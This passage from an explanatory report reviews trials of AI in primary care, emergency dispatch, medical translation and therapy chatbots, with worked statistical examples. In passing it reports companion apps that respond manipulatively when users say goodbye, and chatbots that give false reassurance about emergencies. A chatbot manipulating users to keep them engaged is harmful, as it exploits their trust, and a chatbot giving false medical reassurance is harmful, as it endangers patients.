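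In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to test whether such cases improve health overall. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures over the next 14 days. These included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

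Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

The two results can differ because Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned officers, not patients, and by chance the AI and control groups had very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied a larger share of the AI group, the raw figures will make the tool look worse than it is.

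A simplified example with two clinics shows how this works. The failure rates are invented.

| | Busy clinic | Quiet clinic | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without AI | 3% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Failure rate with AI | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Share of non-AI patients | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of AI patients | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because most AI patients went to the busy clinic, where failures are more common. Comparing officers within each clinic avoids this problem. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each was very uncertain.

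The adjusted result is the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Its interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes a substantial reduction in failures, no effect and a slight increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Most of the patients would have recovered whichever officer they saw, and two weeks is too short to notice the benefits of treatment for conditions such as high blood pressure.

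The evidence that the tool improved the officers' records is firmer. Six family physicians, who didn't know which officers had used AI, reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they agreed the diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care did.

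Officers also left much of the advice unused. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72%. As with the public in the UK study, correct suggestions often had little effect on what people did.

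The model cost four cents per patient to use, excluding development and maintenance of the system. In an analysis the researchers added later, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool. Mateen called the trial "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Patients had agreed to take part in a study of an AI tool, but they never saw it and didn't know whether their officer had it. They were equally satisfied either way. This arrangement avoids several of the risks of consumer chatbots, since a patient can't become attached to or be flattered by a tool she never talks to. But only the officer gains any new ability. A patient like the boy with the heart defect may benefit greatly from it, but his mother is no better able to judge his next fever.

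### Do clinicians lose their own skills?

A clinician who uses AI every day may become worse at working without it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern about their own tool and cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. The AI in that study marked possible growths on the video during an examination and wasn't conversational. After clinics introduced it, doctors found growths in a smaller share of the examinations they performed without it. The study was observational, so another change over the same period, such as in the doctors' workload, might explain the decline.

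An earlier study at Penda offers some evidence that AI can teach clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. During the study, the share of their visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, so they were avoiding serious problems more often before the tool pointed them out.

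That is what we would expect if officers were learning medicine, but they may also have learned which details to type in to prevent an alert. Even if those details were medically important, such as a missing temperature, the officers still had the tool when they recorded them. Neither Penda study tested how officers who had grown used to the tool managed without it. Supervised tests have done this for students, showing which ones learned something from AI and which only handed in better work.

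How the tool fits into the work probably matters. AI Consult comments after the officer has written something, so she has to form her own view first. A tool that proposed a diagnosis before she had examined the patient would give her less practice, and she might accept a wrong answer that she would otherwise have avoided. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study of 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. Some of the model's answers were wrong, and the invitations to take part hadn't mentioned this. As the title indicates, the model's help made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

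Some loss of skill may be acceptable, as it is for navigators who use GPS, as long as the clinician can still tell when the tool is wrong. The physicians at Penda judged about 4% of the red alerts they reviewed to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinician who had stopped thinking for herself would follow those alerts as readily as the rest.

### When the alternative is no doctor

According to Agweyu and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. Many people can't see a doctor, so for them it would be pointless to ask whether a chatbot is as good as one. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who wasn't involved in the Penda trial, told Michigan Public that he was most excited about AI's potential to increase access to care. The trial didn't test this, since all its patients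 had already reached a clinic.

A chatbot doesn't necessarily help someone just because they have no doctor. The control group in the UK study had no doctor to ask either, and they did at least as well as the people with chatbots. For a person with an internet connection and no doctor, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot and a search engine, a pharmacist or an experienced neighbour. Current models may well be more useful than these alternatives, particularly if they ask good questions, but showing this would take an experiment like that of Bean and colleagues with newer models.

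Mistakes also do more harm when there is no doctor. A patient who gets bad advice from ChatGPT can show it to their doctor the following week, but someone with nobody to show it to may act on it for months. Poor access to care therefore doesn't justify accepting a much less accurate chatbot. False reassurance can be worse than no advice if it keeps someone at home who would otherwise have gone to the hospital.

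Suppose a mother lives four hours by bus from the nearest clinic, and her daughter has a fever. The journey costs a week's wages, so she can't make it for every fever. If a chatbot helps her tell dangerous fevers from the others more reliably than her neighbours' advice does, it gives her a new capability, even though it will sometimes be wrong. If it only ever tells her to see a doctor, it adds nothing, because she already knew a doctor would be best. And if it correctly tells her to leave tonight but there is no bus until Monday, she understands her daughter's condition better but still can't get her treated.

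Her government has more options than she does. It could pay for a night bus or train a clinical officer for her village, and the fact that a chatbot is better than nothing for her this evening isn't a good reason to do neither. The government needn't choose between these plans and a tool like AI Consult, which at four cents a patient would add little to the cost of employing the officer.

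## Emergency response: calls, dispatch and disasters

A person who calls an ambulance has to trust whoever answers, because she has no time to compare advice or think it over. AI may now take part in that call by translating her words, prompting the dispatcher or, on some lines, answering the phone.

### From answering the call to first aid

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Copenhagen's emergency medical service handles about 130,000 calls a year. The police answer the emergency number, 112, and bring in a medical dispatcher, who is a nurse or a paramedic. The dispatcher finds out where the patient is, works out what is wrong and how urgent it is, sends help, and tells the caller what to do until it arrives. If the dispatcher suspects a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops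 pumping blood, she sends an ambulance and a doctor while talking the caller through chest compressions.

AI can help with any of these steps. It can answer routine calls, transcribe or translate speech, pick out an address, suggest how urgent a call is, point out what a dispatcher may have missed, and draft first-aid instructions. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes such tools as support for dispatchers' decisions and says they can ease problems such as staff shortages. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 774 US centres in which one in four dispatch positions was vacant between 2019 and 2022.

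*Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports that 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes both centres that depend on AI every day and those only considering it. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed thought AI should start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

### Routine calls

AI talks to the public most directly on non-emergency lines. At Lake County 911 in Indiana, an AI call taker named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Westcomm, a regional dispatch centre, is introducing a multilingual system in phases. The Salt Lake Valley centre scheduled its assistant for 4 December 2026 and kept trained dispatchers on 911 calls,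 according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

AVA's total measures its workload but doesn't show what happened to people who rang the routine line with an emergency. To use hypothetical rates, if one in 200 of the 35,000 callers had an emergency and AVA recognised 95% of them, it would have missed about nine people. A centre that uses such an agent should publish the real rates, along with how long callers with emergencies waited for a person.

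For some tools, we have only the vendor's claims. Motorola Solutions (2026) advertises real-time translation and information for first responders before dispatch, but a press release isn't evidence that either works on real calls.

### A model that listened in Copenhagen

Blomberg and colleagues ran their trial in 2018 and 2019, before today's chatbots, using a model that analysed calls without speaking to anyone. Every second, it used the conversation so far to estimate the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the call was randomly assigned to have an alert either shown on the dispatcher's screen or hidden. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls this way and analysed the 654 that were eligible, confirmed cardiac arrests.

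Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alerts and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that chance could explain. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

The model itself detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But more than four in five of its alerts were false, and, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, it gave no reasons for them. Dispatchers may therefore reasonably trust their own judgment instead. The trial also left little room for improvement, because it included only calls in which the model suspected an arrest, and dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of those without help.

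Blomberg and colleagues estimate that obeying every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That could be worthwhile in a city with spare ambulances, but elsewhere other patients would wait longer. The model would also have needed to be more reliable, since it missed a quarter of all calls because of downtime.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. Lee, Kim and Chang's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026) found 18 studies published since 2021, only two of them randomised trials. In the second trial, by Spangler and colleagues, dispatchers who had too few ambulances prioritised correctly 68.3% of the time with a model's risk scores and 62.5% without them, but the trial had a high risk of bias.

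Only two of the 18 studies used large language models, and neither involved real calls. In one, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time about which request should get an ambulance first. Agreement rose to 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous, but those are the cases where a dispatcher would least need help. The review left out preprints and conference papers, where much AI research first appears.

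The other study, *DispatchMAS* (2025), tested AI in the dispatcher's own role, with a second AI agent playing the caller. Four physicians rated 100 simulated calls and judged the advice appropriate in 91% of them. This is encouraging for a prototype, but simulated callers don't face the physical problems that real callers can, such as dropping the phone or being unable to roll a patient onto his back.

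AI can also help after a call ends, when a mistake is less dangerous. In Nashville, *LogiDebrief* (2025) checked call-takers' work against the centre's procedures. It helped review 1,701 real calls and saved about 312 hours, or 11 minutes per call. Later callers may benefit if call-takers learn from the reviews.

### When everyone calls at once

A hurricane can bring more calls than a centre can answer, so dispatchers have to choose which to take first. In *TRIDENT*, Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025) propose a system for the Caribbean that ranks waiting calls. A language model reads the transcript, and a formula awards up to 100 points for the hazard, the threat to life, vulnerable people and the number of people affected. A caller who reports in creole that children are trapped in a fire scores 80: 25 for the fire, 30 for an imminent threat, 15 for the children's vulnerability and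 10 because there are at least two of them. The system assesses distress in the voice separately, because a trained responder may describe a catastrophe calmly. A dispatcher still decides what help to send.

The system is designed to work offline, which would have been useful in Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria knocked out 95% of mobile phone towers. Galbraith and colleagues haven't yet tested it on real emergency calls.

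Many people in a disaster only need information, such as which road is open or where to find water. A chatbot could answer thousands of them at once and keep the emergency line free for people who need rescuing. But the right answer may change within the hour, and the same mistake can reach everyone who asks. If the chatbot wrongly lists a bridge as open, it could send a whole neighbourhood towards the flood. The agency that runs it should restrict it to current official notices and show when each one was issued. The agency will also need radio and loudspeakers to reach people whose phones have stopped working.

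### Is it right to defer in an emergency?

Dependence and the incentive to prolong conversations, two of the usual worries about chatbots, are weaker concerns here. Dependence hardly arises, since the cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen averaged under seven minutes. The provider is usually a public service, which gains nothing by keeping a caller on the line. Companies still profit from selling the software. Axon, for example, supplies the technology behind "Ashley", the agent on the Boulder police's non-emergency line, according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). But Axon's customer is the police department, and its incentive is to impress the department with figures such as calls handled.

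The caller has no chance to compare, consent or check. In most settings that would count heavily against a use of AI, but in an emergency there is a good argument for deferring to the dispatcher anyway. Both want the same thing, the dispatcher knows more about how to achieve it, and every question takes time. Sharma and colleagues would put immediate safety before empowerment in an acute crisis, and they consider it common and appropriate to treat medical professionals as authorities. Obedience can also be empowering, as when a man who has never learned first aid keeps blood flowing to his wife's brain by following instructions exactly.

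However, this justifies deferring only to someone who deserves it. Sharma and colleagues note that medical institutions require doctors to have substantial ethical training because patients depend on them so much. Software has no such training, so the centre has to earn callers' trust in it by testing it before use and publishing its errors. The public can then give or refuse consent in advance through the officials who decide whether to buy the software.

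Deference makes false reassurance more dangerous. Some chatbots already advise patients to wait when they need emergency care, and a caller who believes she has reached the emergency services has even less reason to doubt the advice. A centre could let software raise the urgency of a call but allow only a person to lower it. This would lead to some false alarms, as happened in Copenhagen, but they usually do less harm than a missed emergency.

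An AI agent can also delay a caller in reaching a person, if she has to explain her chest pain to software before it transfers her. But it may shorten her wait by taking calls that would otherwise occupy a dispatcher, such as a complaint about a barking dog. A fair test would measure how long people with emergencies wait on both lines, before and after the centre introduces the agent.

Unequal accuracy is harder to address because the people it harms can't tell that others get better service. Guey and colleagues had 11 models assign invented police calls to one of five levels of urgency. The calls came in pairs that differed only in someone's religious appearance, race or sex. The average difference was 0.015 levels for calls about violence in progress, but 0.207 for calls that left the danger unclear.

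The effects varied too much to fit a simple stereotype. A man who abandoned a bag in a subway station drew a more urgent response if he appeared to be Muslim, but a man reported for following a caller home drew a less urgent response in English if he was described as Black. Differences by sex were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English. Human dispatchers also have trouble with unclear calls. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of incidents in progress and 83% of others. A centre that tested a model only in English, on obvious emergencies, would miss most of these problems.

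### A caller who doesn't speak the dispatcher's language

Language barriers were a common reason Copenhagen's listening model missed cardiac arrests, according to Lee and colleagues. Translation could therefore save lives if it is good enough. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) had nine bilingual clinicians rate recordings of scripted ear, nose and throat appointments in English and Spanish, without telling them which translations came from AI.

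| Rating out of 5 | Certified interpreters | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct terminology | 4.81 | 4.75 |
| Meaning preserved | 4.82 | 4.70 |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 |
| Confidence in clinical use | 4.82 | 4.22 |

The AI preserved meaning nearly as well as the interpreters did but was harder to follow. The researchers' own university had developed it, and the recordings lacked the shouting and background noise that emergency calls can have. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping a human interpreter involved when the stakes are higher.

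Suppose a woman who speaks only Spanish finds her husband on the kitchen floor and calls 911. The dispatcher speaks only English, and a telephone interpreter will take 90 seconds to join. AI immediately translates the woman's first words, that he fell down and is snoring. The translation is accurate but could mislead, because gasping during cardiac arrest may sound like snoring. The dispatcher asks her to put a hand on his stomach and say "ya" each time he breathes. She says nothing for ten seconds, so the dispatcher tells her to push hard on the middle of his chest and count aloud, and soon hears her counting "uno, dos, tres" at the right speed.

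Neither woman can check the translation, but the dispatcher can hear whether the instructions have worked. When the interpreter joins, he can correct anything the software got wrong. Using AI until then gives the caller 90 seconds of help she would otherwise have lost, and she would very probably approve of it afterwards. If the centre then cancels its interpreters because AI is cheaper, she still gains those first 90 seconds, but the rest of the call may go worse than before. The centre should also have interpreters listen to recordings of translated calls, since an error that neither speaker noticed won't lead to a complaint.

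We can infer little about other callers from the evidence for Spanish. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, McGuire (2025) found that the best systems had error rates of only about 5% to 6% on recordings of people from six different first-language backgrounds. But Galbraith and colleagues cite a study in which a leading system got 89% of words wrong in Jamaican Patois, and a version trained on Patois still got 30% wrong.

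A Jamaican man who speaks standard English at work may shift towards Patois when his house is flooding. The software might classify his speech as English and never offer a translation, leaving the dispatcher with a transcript full of errors. Galbraith and colleagues suggest answering a call sooner when its transcript has a low confidence score, especially if the caller sounds distressed. The dispatcher would then ignore the text and listen to him.

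## Therapy chatbots: evidence of benefit

Treating depression usually takes weeks, and patients do much of the work themselves. Therapy chatbots aim to help them do it. Many draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep them low or anxious.

### What happens in a session

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chatbot Woebot runs a session. It first asks how the user feels and why. If the user's mood is low, Woebot sums up the problem, asks whether it has understood, and then leads the user through an exercise. For example, a woman who tells Woebot that her boss has ignored her email and must be about to fire her would write down that thought, look for the distortion in it (she is treating a guess as a fact)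 and come up with a more balanced one. If the user's mood is good, Woebot asks for three things the user is grateful for.

Software separate from Woebot's language model screens everything a user types for signs that they intend to harm themselves or someone else. If it detects any, Woebot offers the user a list of helplines and doesn't pass the message to the language model. In a two-week trial, the software flagged at least one message from about a fifth of participants, even though the researchers had excluded people with recent suicide attempts or plans. Some of the flagged messages may have been false alarms.

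Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College in the US, shows a button for calling 911 or a crisis line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The user still has to make the call, so the researchers also monitored conversations. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct replies, such as ones that gave medical advice (Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). Someone who downloads an app at home may have nobody monitoring their conversations.

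When a user asks a general assistant for comfort, it usually just responds to what she has written. It can lead her through the same exercise if she knows to ask. But it normally has no course of treatment to follow, doesn't measure her symptoms every week and has no clinician to refer her to.

### Why a waiting list flatters a treatment

The Dartmouth researchers recruited 210 US adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. The app prompted its users every day for the first four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Users spent about six hours with it on average. Dartmouth College funded the trial.

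Dartmouth reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression. That figure compares people with their own earlier scores, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway, which is common among people who join a trial at a low point. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that scores on a depression questionnaire, which range from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points among people on a waiting list. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, followed 305 users of a mental health chatbot without a randomised control group, so they can't establish what their title claims.

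Therabot's advantage over the waiting list was therefore 3.5 points. This is a good result. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites 3.3 points as the smallest change that matters clinically. But the therapy may not account for all of the advantage. Therabot's users knew they were getting a treatment, heard from it every day and rated their own symptoms. The people on the waiting list knew they weren't being treated yet, and they had a reason not to look for help elsewhere because it was on its way.

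Suppose the trial had included a third group, who received a CBT workbook, and that their scores had fallen by 5 points. (This number is invented.)

| Therabot compared with | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 6.13 − 2.63 | 3.50 points |
| Workbook | 6.13 − 5.00 | 1.13 points |

Therabot's users improve by the same amount in both rows, but its advantage is about two-thirds smaller when the other group has something to do. The waiting list is still the right comparison for a person who would otherwise get no help, and almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment. The second row is more useful for anyone who could easily get a workbook.

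Some chatbots don't clearly reduce symptoms even when compared with a waiting list. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the wellbeing app Flourish for six weeks or to wait. By the end, the app's users reported about a third of a standard deviation more positive emotion, and slightly larger gains in resilience and belonging. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among the app's users. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't clearly change, perhaps because the researchers hadn't selected students who were unwell.

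Two of the Flourish researchers work for the company and sit on its board. A third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it. He also led the audit of companion apps in which Flourish was the only one that never responded manipulatively to a goodbye.

### Trials with a tougher comparison

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression scores to use either the app Limbic Care or a digital workbook for six weeks. Both contained the same CBT course, but the app delivered it through conversation and also offered open-ended chats and guided sessions that led to an exercise suited to the user's problem. The researchers paid participants to complete surveys but not to use the materials.

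| Over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in depression score (0–27) | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Fall in anxiety score (0–21) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Completed the final survey | 83% | 83% |

The app held people's attention far better than the workbook, but its users improved no more than the workbook group. The small difference in anxiety could be due to chance. McFadyen and colleagues had expected the app to do better. Because the trial had no waiting-list group, it can't show how much either group would have improved without help.

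Limbic, the company behind the app, employs some of the researchers and also made the workbook. A company in that position could make its product look better by comparing it with a weak alternative. The conflict of interest is less worrying here because the workbook did as well as the app.

About 94 people chose to use the guided sessions, and their overall wellbeing improved more than that of people who made real use of the workbook. Those who chose the sessions may have been more motivated to begin with. The researchers treat the sessions' added benefit as an idea to test by randomly giving only some users access to them.

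Kuta and colleagues tested whether a purpose-built therapy chatbot does better than a general assistant. They recruited 185 adults and analyzed data from 147. One group used ChatMind, which follows solution-focused therapy by asking what the person wants to change and helping them find a small first step. Another group talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapist. Both groups were supposed to have nine sessions in three weeks. A third group only completed questionnaires.

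Depression scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, than in the third group. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression. The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points, but the interval ran from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's, so the trial was too small to show that they are equally good.

Many participants also dropped out. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The paper gives two counts of the people lost by the end, equal to 37% and 52% of the 147. Kuta and several of the other researchers work at universities, but the team recruited some participants through a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company. People who already use such an app may be unusually receptive to a chatbot.

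*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline in Reducing Anxiety* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Hong Kong that randomly assigned 124 parents to a chatbot developed for the study or a nurse hotline, 62 to each. All 62 in the chatbot group completed both questionnaires, but only 41 in the hotline group did. Depression scores fell by 1.45 points with the chatbot and 0.71 with the nurses, a difference that chance could explain.

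The trial can't support the researchers' conclusion that the chatbot was comparable to the hotline. A third of the hotline group is missing from the results, which would make the hotline look worse than it was if the parents who skipped the second questionnaire were mostly those who felt better after the call, or better than it was if they were mostly dissatisfied. Most parents also had few symptoms to start with. The second questionnaire covers the previous two weeks, but parents answered it soon after their conversation, so most of that period came before they had talked to anyone. The chatbot relied on a dataset about Covid-19 vaccines, government rules and healthcare procedures, so it was closer to an information service than to therapy.

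In the Woebot trial, Campellone and colleagues, who all worked for Woebot Health, gave 81 people a version of the chatbot that used a language model and 79 people a version that followed written rules. After two weeks, the groups were about equally satisfied and felt an equally strong bond with the chatbot. The language-model version described people's problems correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based version. But the trial was too small to test for differences between the groups, and the researchers didn't report whether anyone's symptoms improved.

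The researchers checked all 2,207 pieces of text the language model wrote and found no diagnoses, medical advice or offensive language. But Woebot responded poorly to a user who said only that they were hungover, replying that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

### Pooling the trials

The meta-analysis *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials of chatbots that write at least some of their own replies, giving more weight to the more precise trials. On average, the chatbots reduced distress by 0.30 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.59. An effect of that size would leave the average chatbot user less distressed than about 62% of the comparison group.

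Three meta-analyses have appeared since then. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cover only chatbots that use CBT, including scripted ones. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers depression. The table gives the reduction in symptoms in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

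| Meta-analysis | Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features* | 11 | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

The estimates for depression are similar, partly because the meta-analyses share some of the same trials. The evidence for anxiety is weaker.

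The quality of the trials is a bigger problem than the width of the intervals. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rated five of the 14 trials in their analysis at high risk of bias and the other nine as raising some concerns. Trials with clearly positive results were about 3.5 times more likely to be in the analysis than others, which suggests that some disappointing trials went unpublished. Correcting for this didn't lower the estimate, however. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low or very low.

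The trials also differ so much that an average may not describe any of them well. Some of the 14 trials measured nervousness before surgery or in English lessons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new, similar setting could be anywhere from −0.85, a serious harm, to 1.67, a huge benefit. Eight of the ten trials in the analysis by Yuan and colleagues tested chatbots that pick from stored replies, so their results are a poor guide to what a current language model can do.

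Zhang, Zhang and colleagues estimated that effects were 0.20 standard deviations larger in trials that gave the control group nothing than in trials that gave it something. That difference is two-thirds of the overall effect, but with only 14 trials it was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence against the argument about waiting lists, because the estimate was so uncertain and the trials also differed in many other ways. The Limbic Care trial is better evidence on this point, since it randomly assigned people to the app or to a real alternative.

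### Is engagement a benefit?

McFadyen and colleagues made engagement one of their main outcomes, alongside symptoms, because CBT depends on practice between sessions and many patients neglect it. In their trial, people who spent longer on the materials improved faster, whether they had the app or the workbook. The extra practice may have helped them, or people who were already recovering may have had more energy to practise.

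However, a company that wanted to exploit its users would also try to get them to open its app more often and stay longer, and it could use figures like these to promote the app. App users in this trial spent almost four times as long as workbook users to get the same improvement. This comparison is a little unfair to the app, since a tenth of the workbook group printed their copies and the researchers couldn't time their use. An hour of use over six weeks also doesn't suggest that Limbic Care exploited anyone. But the trial shows that engagement can rise a great deal without any extra benefit, so measuring only engagement would have led to the wrong conclusion.

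The bond between user and chatbot is ambiguous in the same way. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. In therapy, a good working relationship helps people talk about difficult things and attempt exercises they would rather avoid. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, told Dartmouth he hadn't expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". Some used it more in the middle of the night, perhaps because nobody else was awake, or because they were beginning to need it to cope until morning.

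Removing everything that makes a chatbot enjoyable to talk to might make it less effective. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found larger effects for chatbots that mainly offered conversation and emotional support than for task-focused ones. The task-focused group included English-speaking practice, so this is weak evidence against structured therapy, but it is a reason not to assume that warmth is only a way of keeping customers. Flourish rewards use with badges and streaks, and it also suggests activities that involve other people, such as complimenting someone.

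How often people use a chatbot is easier to interpret alongside their symptoms. People opened Limbic Care 2.9 times in the first week and once in the sixth. That decline would be a success for a user whose anxiety had lifted, but not for one who was still anxious and had got bored.

### Skills, referral and a planned ending

Relief from depression is valuable in itself, and it can restore a person's energy to work or see friends. It counts more clearly as empowerment if she can manage without the chatbot afterwards, or can at least depend on having it when she needs it. Therabot's users still had lower scores after eight weeks, but they also still had the app, so this doesn't show whether the improvement would have lasted without it. In the trials pooled by Gong and colleagues, the effect on depression shrank from 0.55 standard deviations at the end of treatment to 0.32 at follow-up, and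 the effect on anxiety was no longer clear.

Symptom scores can't show whether someone has learned a skill. To test this directly, researchers could take the app away and, three months later, ask people to work through their thoughts on paper about an upsetting situation, such as a friend cancelling dinner at the last minute. The workbook group would be a useful comparison because they did the exercises without a chatbot suggesting what to write.

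A chatbot can also help by leading people to other care. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 60 people by Sharp and colleagues in which 93% of those given a chatbot entered treatment within three months, compared with 70% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, the difference is only about seven people, but this is the kind of result an empowering product should aim for. In the Limbic Care trial, people in both groups became more inclined to try therapy with a human, so there was no sign that the chatbot put them off.

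Referral matters because human therapy may still work better for people who can get it. Cavalera and colleagues also describe a trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders in conflict zones, in which both a chatbot and human therapy reduced anxiety, but therapy reduced it more. The therapy involved three one-hour sessions a week, which few health services could offer. In a war zone, the chatbot may be the only help available.

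Cavalera and colleagues argue that good therapy gradually reduces a client's dependence on the therapist, whereas a chatbot that is always available encourages "fast-food psychotherapy". They suggest that chatbots may activate the brain's reward system as social media does, but the brain imaging they cite looked at the use of social media and similar platforms, not chatbots. Their point about endings is stronger, because the courses with ChatMind and Limbic Care ended on dates set by the researchers, and a subscription app has no end date unless the company chooses one.

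Therabot's developers will soon have to make this choice. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Jacobson and his colleague Michael Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, and plan to release the chatbot under clinical standards for monitoring safety and outcomes. Several more trials are finishing or about to start.

A woman might start using a therapy app while she waits six months to see a psychologist. The app tells her at the start that the course lasts eight weeks, and it asks about her symptoms every Monday. If her depression score has fallen from 14 to 5 by the eighth week, the app could suggest a session every two weeks, then one a month, and give her a copy of the exercises that helped. If her score is still 14, continuing the same course is unlikely to be enough, and the app should urge her to see her doctor now and offer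 a summary to take with her. In both cases, the company would probably earn less from her than if the app had kept her talking.

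## Delusion, self-harm and suicide: evidence of harm

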